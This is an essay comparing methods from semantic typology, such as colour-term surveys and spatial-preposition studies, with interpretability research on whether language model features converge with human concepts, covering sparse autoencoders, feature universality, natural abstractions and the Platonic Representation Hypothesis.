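# Lessons from semantic typology for judging whether AI concepts converge with human ones

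## Semantic typology, learned features and the question that joins them

Semantic typology is the comparative study of how languages group things, events and relations under words. Colour is its best-known domain. English has separate basic words for green and blue, a distinction that seems self-evident to English speakers but that many languages do not make. Of the 120 languages that Kay and Maffi mapped in *Green and Blue*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, 68 have a single basic word for both colours, which linguists call a "grue" word, and only 30 have a word for each. Another 15 have one basic word that covers green, blue and black.

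The Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, have two words for their grue category, *shandyes* and *yushñus*, which most speakers use interchangeably. Malik-Moraleda, Mahowald and colleagues (2023), in *Concepts Are Restructured During Language Contact*, showed 84 colour chips to 71 people who spoke only Tsimane' and to 30 who had also learned Spanish, which has *verde* for green and *azul* for blue. When the monolinguals named the chips one at a time, neither word got a majority on any chip. When they pointed to all the chips that each word fitted, they chose much the same set for both. The bilinguals, speaking Tsimane', separated the two colours without borrowing Spanish words, using *shandyes* for green and *yushñus* for blue.

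A related question is whether language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text, share human concepts. Researchers report that separately built models develop similar internal patterns, and some take this as a sign that they do. Suppose a model had one pattern for green and another for blue. It would agree with an English speaker and with a bilingual Tsimane' speaker, but not with the bilingual's monolingual neighbour. Anyone who says that a model has "the same concept" as a person therefore has to specify which person, and whether "the same" means covering the same cases, following the same rule, or something looser. Typologists have faced these questions about people for decades, and their procedure is a useful place to start.

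### How typologists compare word meanings

A typologist begins by choosing a domain, such as colour, drinking vessels or spatial relations. Majid (2012), in *A Guide to Stimulus-Based Elicitation for Semantic Categories*, also considers starting from a linguistic form, such as a case ending, and tracing its uses. This works well within a language family but poorly across families, because unrelated languages have no corresponding ending to trace.

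The next step is to build an elicitation grid, which typologists call an etic grid. This is a fixed set of stimuli that speakers of every language in the study will name. *Semantic typology* (Moore, Donelson and colleagues, 2015) gives the International Phonetic Alphabet as the most familiar example, since its vowel chart places vowels from any language by frontness, openness and lip rounding. The World Color Survey, which gathered colour names in 110 languages, used 330 chips, evenly spaced in hue and brightness at a constant saturation. The human eye can distinguish millions of colours, so any set of chips is a small selection, and this limits what a study can find. Some languages also have colour words that depend on texture or succulence, and flat chips can't show this.

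Speakers then name the stimuli. Majid advises letting them describe each one freely and asking what else it might be called only afterwards, since such questions encourage people to answer strategically. Speakers can also misread a stimulus. One picture in a set used to study words like "in" and "on" shows an apple inside a ring. A speaker who takes the ring for a plate will say that the apple is "on" it, and the analyst may then mistake a difference in how two people saw the drawing for a difference between their languages.

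The typologist uses the answers to map each word's *extension*, the set of cases to which the word applies. The map of a word w is the set of items in the grid G that speakers call w. Making it can be as simple as sorting a spreadsheet by word and reading off the stimuli listed under each one.

The last step is to compare the maps. Researchers can count how many languages use one word for both stimuli in each pair, then use statistical methods to turn the counts into a picture in which stimuli that often share a name lie close together. The choice of task affects the result. If Malik-Moraleda and colleagues had relied on chip naming alone, monolingual Tsimane' speakers would have seemed to have no agreed word for the green-blue region of the colour space. The pointing task showed that these speakers share a category there and have two names for it.

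### Meanings, and concepts without words

Typologists want to know a word's *intension*, the rule or meaning that determines which cases it applies to, as well as its extension. Moore and colleagues describe how a speaker of Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, might report that a bee flew into a house. The verb is usually translated as "enter", but its more literal meaning is "become inside", so the sentence would also be true if somebody lowered a toy house over a motionless bee. An English speaker would not say that this bee had flown into anything. The Yucatec verb and the English phrase would have identical maps on a grid that contained only insects flying into houses, but their maps would differ if the grid also included a clip of the toy house.

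For this reason, Moore and colleagues warn that a stimulus study yields a projection of a word's meaning onto the grid, not the word's full extension. Two matching maps are evidence of a shared meaning only to the extent that the grid includes the cases where rival meanings would differ.

The meanings of words also differ from the concepts a person can form. "Lack of a word does not imply lack of a concept," Majid writes. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka had asked how anyone could prove that a concept exists without a word for it. Majid answers that researchers can look at behaviour other than naming, such as how people sort pictures or video clips. *How thought is mapped into words* (Malt and Majid, 2013) describes a problem with studying concepts through the vocabulary of one language. Speakers of English, Hebrew and Japanese divided the same eleven drinking vessels in three different ways.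 If the three groups nonetheless share some general-purpose concepts of vessels, the English words "cup" and "glass" are of little use in identifying them.

Words and concepts are still related. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reviews experiments in which people see a colour briefly and then pick it out from a pair. English speakers do better when the pair straddles the English boundary between green and blue, and speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when it straddles a boundary between Berinmo colour words.

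### Features inside language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the model's *representation* of the token in its context. The individual numbers often have no meaning that a person could name. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a small model in which a single neuron (one position in such a vector) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is that a model tracks more properties of text than it has neurons, so it spreads each property across many neurons.

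Researchers therefore look for *features*: directions or patterns in a model's representations that respond to a particular kind of input, such as Arabic script. A widely used tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's representations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here x is the representation and b is a constant vector. Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and its coefficient f(x), which is never negative, is that feature's strength on a given input. Training penalises both the error between x and the sum and the total strength of the features in use. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features account for any given token. Bricken and colleagues built dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons,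 trained on 8 billion representations. Newer designs enforce sparsity more directly. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses some autoencoders that keep only a set number of the strongest features and others that zero out any feature below a learned threshold. This leaves hundreds of features active out of tens of thousands or more.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels, and researchers name them afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which a feature is strongest. Like a fieldworker's first translation of an unfamiliar word, the name can mislead. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a study of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, one of which became known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that most of the time when this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.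 The label fits the strongest cases but gives a poor idea of the feature's extension. That extension is also a matter of degree, since it depends on how strong a response one counts. Colour words have the same property, and Kay and Maffi model colour categories as fuzzy sets, to which a colour chip can belong to a greater or lesser degree.

### Matching features between two models

*Feature universality* is the claim that separately trained models learn corresponding features. This is difficult to test because a direction in one model's vectors has no obvious counterpart in another's, and the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by describing each feature by its values on a fixed dataset, since any two models can be run on the same data.

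Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the idea to pairs of larger models. They run the same passages through both models, about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens for most model pairs, and record how strongly each feature responds to each token. This gives every feature a list of numbers, with the tokens in the same order for both models. They correlate the lists across the two models and pair each feature with the one whose list correlates most strongly with its own. They then discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, pairs whose top tokens share no keyword, and cases in which several features share one partner. Typically about a fifth of the pairs remain. Finally, they test whether the remaining features are related to one another in similar ways inside each model, and compare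 the score with that of random pairings.

This method works only with models that split text into the same tokens. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by aligning stretches of text across models, and it trains one dictionary for four models together instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards.

This method closely resembles typology. The text sample corresponds to the elicitation grid, a feature's strength on a token corresponds to a speaker's answer, and the correlation compares two extensions. A high correlation therefore shows that two features respond to the same tokens in that sample, but leaves open whether they follow the same rule, just as a grid of flying bees could not separate the Yucatec verb from the English phrase. Bricken and colleagues also compare how features affect a model's predictions, which goes beyond extension. Unlike the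 colour chips used in fieldwork, which exist outside any language, a text sample consists of words, and the people who wrote it had already divided up the world in using them.

### Four claims about agreement

Someone who cites matched features as evidence that models share human concepts could be making any of four claims, each harder to establish than the one before it:

1. Models agree with one another more than chance would produce.
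2. They agree because they found the same structure independently.
3. What they share matches human categories case by case.
4. The match is close enough for oversight, that is, for people, or tools they have checked, to judge and correct what an AI system does.

To show agreement beyond chance, a researcher needs a null model, a simulation of what the data would look like without real agreement. With tens of thousands of features on each side, the best match for any one feature may look good by luck alone. Lan and colleagues, for example, tried to set such a baseline with random pairings.

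Whether two systems arrived at a concept independently depends on their history. The line that bilingual Tsimane' speakers draw between *shandyes* and *yushñus* agrees with the Spanish line between *verde* and *azul* because these speakers learned Spanish, so the two languages should not be counted as separate discoveries of green and blue. Models can also share a history, through common training text and design. When Bricken and colleagues reported a median correlation of 0.72 between best-matched features, the two models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting points. They call this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) compares two sizes of one model family, Gemma-2, and Wang, Ge and colleagues go further by comparing two different architectures.

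Comparing models with each other cannot show that their categories match human ones. That requires judgements on the same items from people who speak different languages. These judgements also need to be compared with the model's item by item. A model that separated green from blue might agree with monolingual Tsimane' speakers about red, black and yellow, and so score fairly well on average while getting the most distinctive part of their colour vocabulary wrong.

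How closely an AI's concepts must match human ones for oversight depends on how the overseer uses the match. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features could let people monitor a network for particular kinds of activity. Anyone using such a monitor relies on the feature's label, including in weak and unusual cases, and a check confined to the strongest examples would miss the problem with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The relevant evidence is therefore where the mismatches occur and what consequences they have.

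A later claim among the four can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, models that learned human categories from human writing could match people closely without having discovered anything independently, and that might be enough for an overseer. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and the sections below test them separately.

People's expectations of the evidence depend a good deal on how they think concepts arise. Some think the world has a structure that any capable learner will find, so different minds arrive at the same concepts. Others think minds share a space of possible meanings, with common dimensions and distances, but divide it in different places. Sceptics think the universals come largely from the investigator, whose own categories shape the stimuli, the coding and therefore the agreement.

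## The view that a shared world gives different minds the same concepts

Some ways of grouping things are more useful than others because they support more predictions. Animals that bark also tend to have fur, bite and chase cats, so a learner that groups them together can predict several things about the next one it meets. Grouping dogs with Tuesdays would support no such predictions. A grouping's usefulness depends partly on what the learner needs, but also on which properties go together in the world, which is the same for everyone. Two learners that face the same world and have similar tasks should therefore tend to find the same groupings, even if one is a person and the other a computer program.

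On this view, agreement between learners is evidence that their categories reflect regularities in the world, and the evidence is stronger the less the learners otherwise have in common. Two people from one village may share a category because they learned it from the same elders. When speakers of unrelated languages on different continents share it, a regularity in what they all observe is a better explanation than a common teacher. The view is only that recurring categories are not arbitrary, so it allows for exceptions. A learner that never encounters snow has no reason to form a category for it, and one with a single narrow task may get by with a shortcut.

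### Eleven colours in twenty languages

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay challenged the idea that languages group colours arbitrarily. Colours shade into one another without visible breaks, so if languages group anything arbitrarily, we would expect them to do so with colour. Berlin and Kay used interviews with speakers of 20 languages and a search of the literature on 78 more.

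In the interviews that Kay and Cook describe in *World Color Survey*, the interviewer first asked questions, with no colours in view, to find the smallest set of simple words with which the speaker could name any colour. Berlin and Kay called these words the language's basic colour terms. The interviewer then laid a clear sheet over a board of 329 colour chips. For each term, the speaker marked on the sheet all the chips that the term could describe, and then the chip or chips that were its best example.

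Berlin and Kay concluded that every language draws its basic colour terms from the same eleven categories: black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. They also proposed a partly fixed order in which languages acquire these terms. A language with two terms groups white with red and yellow, and black with green and blue. Languages with more terms divide these groups further, and have separate terms for green and blue only after they have separate terms for red and yellow. On this account, a language with a single word for green and blue has the same underlying categories as English, in a less divided form. The best examples of each colour supported the idea of shared categories better than the boundaries did. According to *Basic Color Terms and Basic Color Categories*, best examples fell in narrow regions of the colour board however many terms a language had,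 while speakers were unreliable about where each colour ended.

The sample was a poor basis for a claim about all languages. Seventeen of the 20 were written languages of industrial societies, which might name colours alike because they trade in the same dyes, paints and printed goods. For most languages Berlin and Kay tested a single speaker in the San Francisco area, and every speaker also knew English. Knowing English could have strongly influenced their answers, as Spanish did for the bilingual Tsimane' speakers who split their grue category where Spanish does. Berlin and Kay also judged by eye whether the categories from different languages lay close together, and the anthropologist John Lucy later argued that their procedure guaranteed that they would find universals.

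### The World Color Survey

Berlin, Kay and William Merrifield began the World Color Survey in 1976 to test the findings in the field. Fieldworkers from SIL International, an organisation with a network of linguist-missionaries, collected the colour names. The survey covered 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, all spoken in small, non-industrial societies. Fieldworkers were instructed to find at least 25 speakers of each language, both men and women, who spoke no other language if possible. The average was 24, although a few languages, such as Amarakaeri in Peru, had only six.

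Ten of the 330 chips were neutral, running from white through grey to black, and the other 320 combined 40 hues with eight levels of lightness, each at the strongest saturation available for that combination. The naming task differed from Berlin and Kay's. Instead of first interviewing speakers to settle on a list of terms, the fieldworker showed them the chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, asked for a short name for each, and worked out from the answers which terms were basic. Speakers could not see a chip's neighbours when they named it, so they had less opportunity to draw a tidy boundary. They saw the whole board only afterwards, when they chose the best example of each term.

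### A test for clustering

People easily see clusters in randomly scattered points, so looking at the survey's maps could not settle the argument. In *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, Kay and Regier (2003) therefore measured how closely the colour terms clustered and compared the result with what chance would produce.

Kay and Regier first reduced each term to a point in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two points is meant to reflect how different the colours look. One dimension is lightness. The other two form a plane, where direction gives the hue and distance from the centre gives the saturation. For each speaker who used a term, they calculated the centroid, or average position, of the chips that the speaker gave that name. They then averaged these centroids across the speakers of the language and moved the result to the most similar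 chip on the board.

Next they measured how dispersed the points were. They took each term c in each language l, found the closest term c* in every other language l*, and added up the distances:

D = Σ(l, l*) Σ(c in l) min(c* in l*) distance(c, c*)

A low D means a term in one language usually has a close neighbour in the others. D can be low even when languages have different numbers of terms. A grue term, for example, has its centroid somewhere between green and blue, so its nearest neighbour in English would be one of those two, at a moderate distance.

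D is hard to interpret without a null model to compare it with. The terms of a real language are likely to be spread out over the colour space whether or not languages agree with each other, because a vocabulary with three terms crowded into one corner and none elsewhere would be of little use. A null model that scattered each language's terms at random would lack this spacing, so the real data could differ from it for a reason unrelated to universals.

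Kay and Regier avoided the problem by rotating each real language's terms in the hue plane. They turned all the terms in a language by the same random angle, and used a different angle for each language. A rotation might turn a term for red into a term for yellow, and the same language's term for yellow into one for green. This keeps the internal organisation of each vocabulary but removes any agreement between languages about which hues to name. Kay and Regier then moved the rotated points to the most similar chips, as before. Black and white lie on the axis of rotation and do not move, so any agreement about them is also present in the simulated data and cannot produce the result.

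Kay and Regier made 1,000 rotated versions of the survey and calculated D for each. The real D was lower than all of them (P < 0.001). They also compared the survey with Berlin and Kay's 20 languages and found the two closer together than in any of 1,000 rotated versions. This held even without the three unwritten languages in the older sample, which answers the worry that only industrial societies name colours alike.

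### What clustering establishes

Beating the null model shows that colour terms cluster around certain points more than chance would predict, but not that languages have the same categories. Kay and Regier found that the chips at the centres of English colour terms had an average of 153 speakers' centroids each, against 61 for the other chips. But one of the peaks in the survey lies between English green and blue, where grue terms have their centres. The peaks nearest English red and yellow are also slightly offset from the English centres, probably because most of these languages group pink with red and orange with yellow. Such points are best described as *attractors*, groupings that languages recognise more often than chance would predict, though Kay and Cook mention a few languages that go against the general pattern.

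The null model also treats languages as independent. Two languages that inherited their colour words from a common ancestor, or borrowed them from the same neighbour, would have similar colour words, which would lower D. Because the survey covers 45 families, inheritance is unlikely to explain the whole result, but the P value would be less extreme if the simulation had allowed for it.

In colour research, the strongest support for this view comes from the chips that speakers choose as the best examples of their colour terms. Regier, Kay and Cook (2005), in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, counted these choices in the survey and found peaks at or near English white, black, red, yellow, green and blue. They then measured how far the survey's terms were from Berlin and Kay's, using first the centroid (the centre of each category) and then the best example.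 The total distance per language averaged about 6,392 for centroids and 5,597 for best examples. If speakers only picked the middle of each category in their language, the best examples should have been no closer together than the centroids.

The same researchers tried to predict colour boundaries from best examples. Their model assigns every other chip to one of a language's best examples, letting some colours cover a wider range than others. For Berinmo, whose boundaries differ from those of English, it assigned 90% of the chips correctly. A fair fit is not surprising, since the model had five adjustable settings for five colour terms. Still, the result shows that a language can have unusual boundaries without having unusual best examples.

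The Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, are another case. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, found that Hadza speakers left many colours unnamed and agreed little about the names of most others. But when the researchers analysed how individuals used their terms, they found early forms of the familiar categories spread across the community. This fits the idea of an attractor that acts on individuals before their language has settled on a word, although only researchers who already knew the categories could see the pattern.

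### Shared eyes or a shared world

Even if the colour universals are real, they may arise because people everywhere have much the same eyes, rather than because they share a world. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* lists perceptual, environmental and social explanations researchers have proposed, and only the environmental ones are about regularities outside the observer.

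Experiments on how colour words spread do not clearly support the view that a shared world produces shared concepts. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, volunteers learned invented colour terms from a few examples and applied them to other colours. As the terms passed along chains of learners, they came to resemble the systems in the World Color Survey. The researchers allowed only two to six terms so that the volunteers couldn't reproduce English's eleven basic terms, but the volunteers still had human eyes and had grown up with English colour words. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes a simulation in which artificial agents develop colour names by interacting. Kay and Cook report that giving such agents the human ability to tell similar hues apart was enough to produce naming systems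 much like the survey's.

If the human eye is enough to explain why people agree about colour, we can infer little from their agreement about what a learner without eyes would do. Defenders of the shared-world view can reply that eyes evolved to pick up differences that matter in the environment. That may be true, but a learner with other senses would still have no reason to agree about colour. AI models are an attractive test because they do not share human biology, and three versions of the shared-world view have been developed about them.

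### Universal features in vision models

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, a version of feature universality that covers both features and the connections between them. Its examples came from networks that classify photographs. One was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle. Another was a neuron that responds when one side of a small patch has fine detail and the other is smooth, as often happens where an object stands out against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found both kinds in four network designs, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual objects.

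They called this evidence anecdotal, since it covered only a couple of simple features. They also described how neurons in two networks could appear to match without having the same meaning. For example, a neuron for fur in one network and a neuron for dogs' bodies in another would respond to many of the same photographs.

Olah and colleagues did much to rule out such mistakes for curve detectors in one network, InceptionV1. They drew artificial curves and checked that the neurons responded to these and not to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph, the response passed from one detector to the next in the family. They traced the connections through which the network builds a curve detector out of simpler parts. They then set the connections of a new detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is evidence about the rule a neuron follows as well as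 the cases it responds to. Fieldworkers would welcome similar evidence about a word. But Olah and colleagues had not yet done the same work on matching neurons in other networks, which the claim of universality requires.

They suggested that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time and hope that these stop changing every year.

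### Natural abstractions

Curved edges appear in almost every photograph, so it may be no surprise that many networks detect them. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed a reason to expect agreement about trees, cars and people as well. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from 2021, Wentworth starts from the fact that most details of a thing have no effect at a distance. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, one needs only the gear's angle of rotation. If X is the full state of the gear, Y is the state of something far away and f(X) is a short summary, then f is a good abstraction when

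P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

so that someone who knows the summary gains nothing from knowing about each atom.

The hypothesis is that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, that people use those summaries as their everyday concepts, and that a wide range of other learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and hopes to prove theorems about the third.

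*Natural Latents* (2025) addresses the mathematics. A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose two people each watch a long series of tosses of the same bent coin. The coin's bias is a natural latent because it meets two conditions. Once someone knows the bias, the first series gives no further information about the second, and either series alone is enough to estimate the bias very closely.

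If two learners each have a latent that meets both conditions, they can in principle translate between their latents. Suppose the two series are independent once A is known, and B can be worked out from either series alone. Given A, the value of B worked out from one series must be independent of the value worked out from the other. But the two values are always the same, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So anyone who knows A also knows B. Either learner's latent can serve as A and the other's as B, so each latent determines the other. *Natural Latents* also suggests, without proving it, that systems with limited capacity to pass on information will tend to use such latents when they exist.

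Human languages are an obvious difficulty for this view. A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that languages, cultures and even academic fields form different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. On this account, an abstraction may be useful without being the only one that would work. Another commenter gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by the position of a third, reference island relative to the stars. This island is sometimes imaginary, so some anthropologists were mistaken in thinking it was an emergency refuge. The navigators and the anthropologists were considering the same sea and the same task, but their methods of navigation had given them different concepts.

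Wentworth replies that minds need not use all the same abstractions. People near the equator may have no concept of snow, and others may distinguish many kinds. Wentworth claims that the possible abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people cannot have concepts of snow that are almost but not quite the same. This would explain how someone can learn a word from a handful of examples. Colour is a hard case for this claim. Kay and Cook report that languages with terms roughly equivalent to red, yellow, green and blue differ slightly in where the best examples fall. These differences are much smaller than those between speakers of one language, but a discrete set of concepts should rule out such slight differences.

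Critics have also found gaps in the theory itself. One is that what counts as shared information depends on how an investigator divides a system into parts. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a line or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is shared information and a candidate for a natural abstraction. If the investigator instead describes the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, only the midpoint reveals the side, so the side is no longer shared information. Wentworth answers that the physical world has a preferred division into regions of space that affect their neighbours. This works well for gears, but the corresponding division for kinship or politeness is less clear.

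A second gap, which matters more for comparing models, is that the theorems cover what information a learner has but not how it stores that information. Two models could both contain all the information about trees but store it so differently that no simple comparison would find a match. Wentworth accepts this criticism, and *Natural Latents* claims only that translation is possible in principle.

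### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the most ambitious version of this view, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same objects, and a good enough learner would infer the objects from either.

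Huh and colleagues give three arguments for convergence. First, every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer will do well on many tasks than on a few. Second, if a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to be able to express it, whereas small models fall short in different ways. Third, although a very large model could fit the same data in countless ways, neural networks tend to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size, which would narrow the range of solutions.

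Only the first argument attributes convergence mainly to the world and its tasks. The second assumes that a single best representation exists, which is much of what is in dispute, and the third relies on a bias in the learners. If all neural networks favour the same kind of simplicity, they might agree because they are built alike, which may also be why people agree about colour.

Huh and colleagues also sketch what the common representation might be. They imagine a world of separate events, each of which a learner can observe as a picture, a word or something else. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events a and b occur together than they would by chance:

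PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Some models learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, such a model does best when the similarity between its vectors for two observations equals their pointwise mutual information (a measure of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance) plus a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one word, any two pictures occur together just as often as the corresponding words. A model that learns from the pictures and one that learns from the words will then arrive at the same similarities.

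Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations, and no human language meets this condition for pictures and words. A "grue" word, which means both green and blue, covers cases that a colour photograph keeps apart, and semantic typology studies how languages differ in the cases they combine. Huh and colleagues add that no picture conveys a belief in free speech. They expect richer descriptions to help, since a speaker with one word for green and blue can still say that something is the colour of leaves. In a preliminary test, longer, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

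Their original evidence used neighbour overlap. For each input, one finds the k other inputs that a model represents as most similar to it, does the same with a second model, and works out what share of the neighbours are the same. The score is the average over all n inputs:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

Here N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the sets of neighbours of input i in the two models. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models in this way on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more like one another than weaker models were.

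They then compared language models with vision models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, about one in six of a picture's neighbours matched the neighbours of its caption. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still to explain. Overlap was higher for CLIP, which had learned from pictures and text together, as one would expect if common training material also produces agreement.

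In a smaller case study on colour, Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models, which learn only from text, arrange colour words much as people judge the colours' similarity. They also obtained roughly the same arrangement from photographs, by counting how often colours appear near each other. This suggests that a learner can recover the layout of human colour space without human eyes, although both sources depend on human vision, because people with human eyes wrote the text and engineers design cameras and image formats to suit those eyes.

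Researchers have since questioned both the numbers and their interpretation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions how much of the similarity is more than chance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap, and that researchers don't agree on what the models would be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have similar representations but rejects the Platonic account of why. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations cannot converge to them.

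*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a mental state occurs in response to both horses and cows on a dark night, knowing when it occurs doesn't settle whether it means "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow". Similarity scores depend on the same sort of evidence, so two models can score highly even when it is unclear what either one represents. The paper suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks. Olah and colleagues did something close to this when they traced where a network sends the output of its curve detectors.

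### What the view predicts

The shared-world view and its rivals lead to different predictions. If minds share only a space of meanings and each community divides it by convention, learners should agree on which colours are similar but could divide them into categories in many different ways. If the world supplies the categories, the same ones should recur, with few intermediate ones. If investigators create the universals, agreement should weaken when they change the stimuli, the coding or the measure, whereas categories supplied by the world should survive such changes.

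Agreement should also increase as learners become more capable and take on more kinds of task, and it should persist between learners that share no training data, design or ancestry. If it weakens as learners have less of these in common, a common source explains it better than a shared world does. Agreement should be closer on concepts of trees and gears, whose properties occur together regardless of what anyone thinks, than on the concept of justice, which depends more on human instincts and history.

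The most distinctive prediction is that a category found in one kind of mind should later be found in another. Olah and colleagues say that finding a feature first in an artificial network and then in an animal's brain would be extremely strong evidence. Some neuroscientists have suggested the Olah group's detector of fine and smooth detail as a candidate. The equivalent for word meanings would be a grouping that models form without learning from human language and that no widely spoken language has a word for, but that fieldworkers then find named in several unrelated languages.

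## The view that minds share a space of meanings but divide it differently

Two people can agree about how alike things are and still sort them into different groups. Both may think teal lies between green and blue, although one calls it green and the other blue. On the second view of agreement between minds, the things a word applies to fill a region of a shared space in which similar things lie close together. Languages may differ a great deal in where they draw the boundaries between regions, but very similar things should usually share a word, and a word that applies to two things should also apply to whatever lies between them.

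The main evidence outside colour comes from words for spatial relations, such as "in" and "on". Colour researchers could take their space of meanings from studies of human vision, but typologists had no such source for spatial relations, so they had to work out from the languages themselves whether a shared space exists.

### Nine languages and 71 pictures

Levinson and Meira (2003), in *‘Natural Concepts’ in the Spatial Topological Domain*, begin with what they call the orthodox assumptions about spatial language. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that the simplest spatial concepts are containment, contact and closeness. Many linguists treated these as basic units of thought, written IN, ON, UNDER and so on, and assumed that prepositions and other small words express them directly. On this view, a child learning to talk only has to attach each word to a concept it already has, so the prepositions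 of unrelated languages should have nearly the same meanings.

Levinson and Meira compared nine unrelated languages: Basque, Dutch, Ewe from West Africa, Lao, Lavukaleve from the Solomon Islands, Tiriyó and Trumai from South America, Yélî Dnye from Papua New Guinea, and Yucatec Maya. They elicited descriptions with a booklet of 71 line drawings that the psycholinguist Melissa Bowerman had first developed. Each drawing shows a yellow object and a black-and-white one, such as a cup on a table or an apple in a bowl. The researcher asked, "Where is the cup?" If speakers had no tables or books, the researcher described a similar local scene.

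Levinson and Meira recorded the prepositions in the answers, words that do the same job but follow the noun, and nouns like "top" and "side". They left out verbs, even though speakers of Dutch and several of the other languages also use verbs to say whether a cup "stands" or "lies" somewhere. They thought leaving verbs out was not entirely legitimate, but the claim they were testing was about prepositions and their equivalents.

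### No common core for "in" and "on"

Their first hypothesis was that all languages share basic categories such as IN and ON. Languages could classify borderline scenes, such as an arrow through an apple, differently, as long as they all grouped together some central scenes, such as objects wholly inside containers.

Levinson and Meira laid out the 71 pictures in a fixed arrangement and, for each language, drew a loop around the pictures that most speakers described with the same word. When they overlaid the loops of four languages, they found no two pictures in the IN and ON areas that all four grouped together. The only group that all four shared was three pictures of one thing under another, and Levinson and Meira suspected that even this group might not survive a larger sample. Four languages are enough to refute a proposed universal, though too few to establish one.

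Some of the categories have no English equivalent. Tiriyó speakers used 16 words for the pictures. One of them, *hkao*, means "in water", and another, *awëe*, describes something that hangs down on both sides of its support. The word that covered the most pictures, *pë(kë)*, means roughly "attached to". Several speakers accepted it even for chewing gum stuck to a table, where being hard to remove mattered more than being on top.

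This test may exaggerate how much languages differ, because people tend to choose the most specific word that fits. Yélî Dnye has a word for attachment, *p:uu*, and another, *'nedê*, for attachment by spiking. Shown clothes pinned to a line, two of the four speakers first said *p:uu* and two said *'nedê*. The two who first said *'nedê* also accepted *p:uu*, but the other two would not accept *'nedê*. This suggests that *'nedê* names a kind of *p:uu*, much as "inside" names a kind of "in". A map of people's usual answers could therefore separate two pictures that a broader word also covers. Levinson and Meira acknowledge that specific words can obscure patterns across languages, but they did not know most of the nine languages well enough to remove such words from the comparison. Their result rules out a universal core in the words people normally use for these scenes, but it is weaker evidence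 against a broader category that those words subdivide.

### The search for a single arrangement

The second hypothesis was that languages divide the space differently but share the same layout. Colour seems to work this way. No known language has a word for yellow and purple that leaves out the hues between them. If spatial relations work similarly, researchers should be able to arrange the pictures so that every word in every language covers an unbroken area.

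Levinson and Meira could not try every arrangement, since the number of ways to order 71 pictures has more than 100 digits. They started from plausible groups and used a computer program to check which pictures ended up as neighbours. Their best arrangement still split two Lavukaleve categories and one Yucatec category. Moving pictures to reunite these categories broke up categories in other languages.

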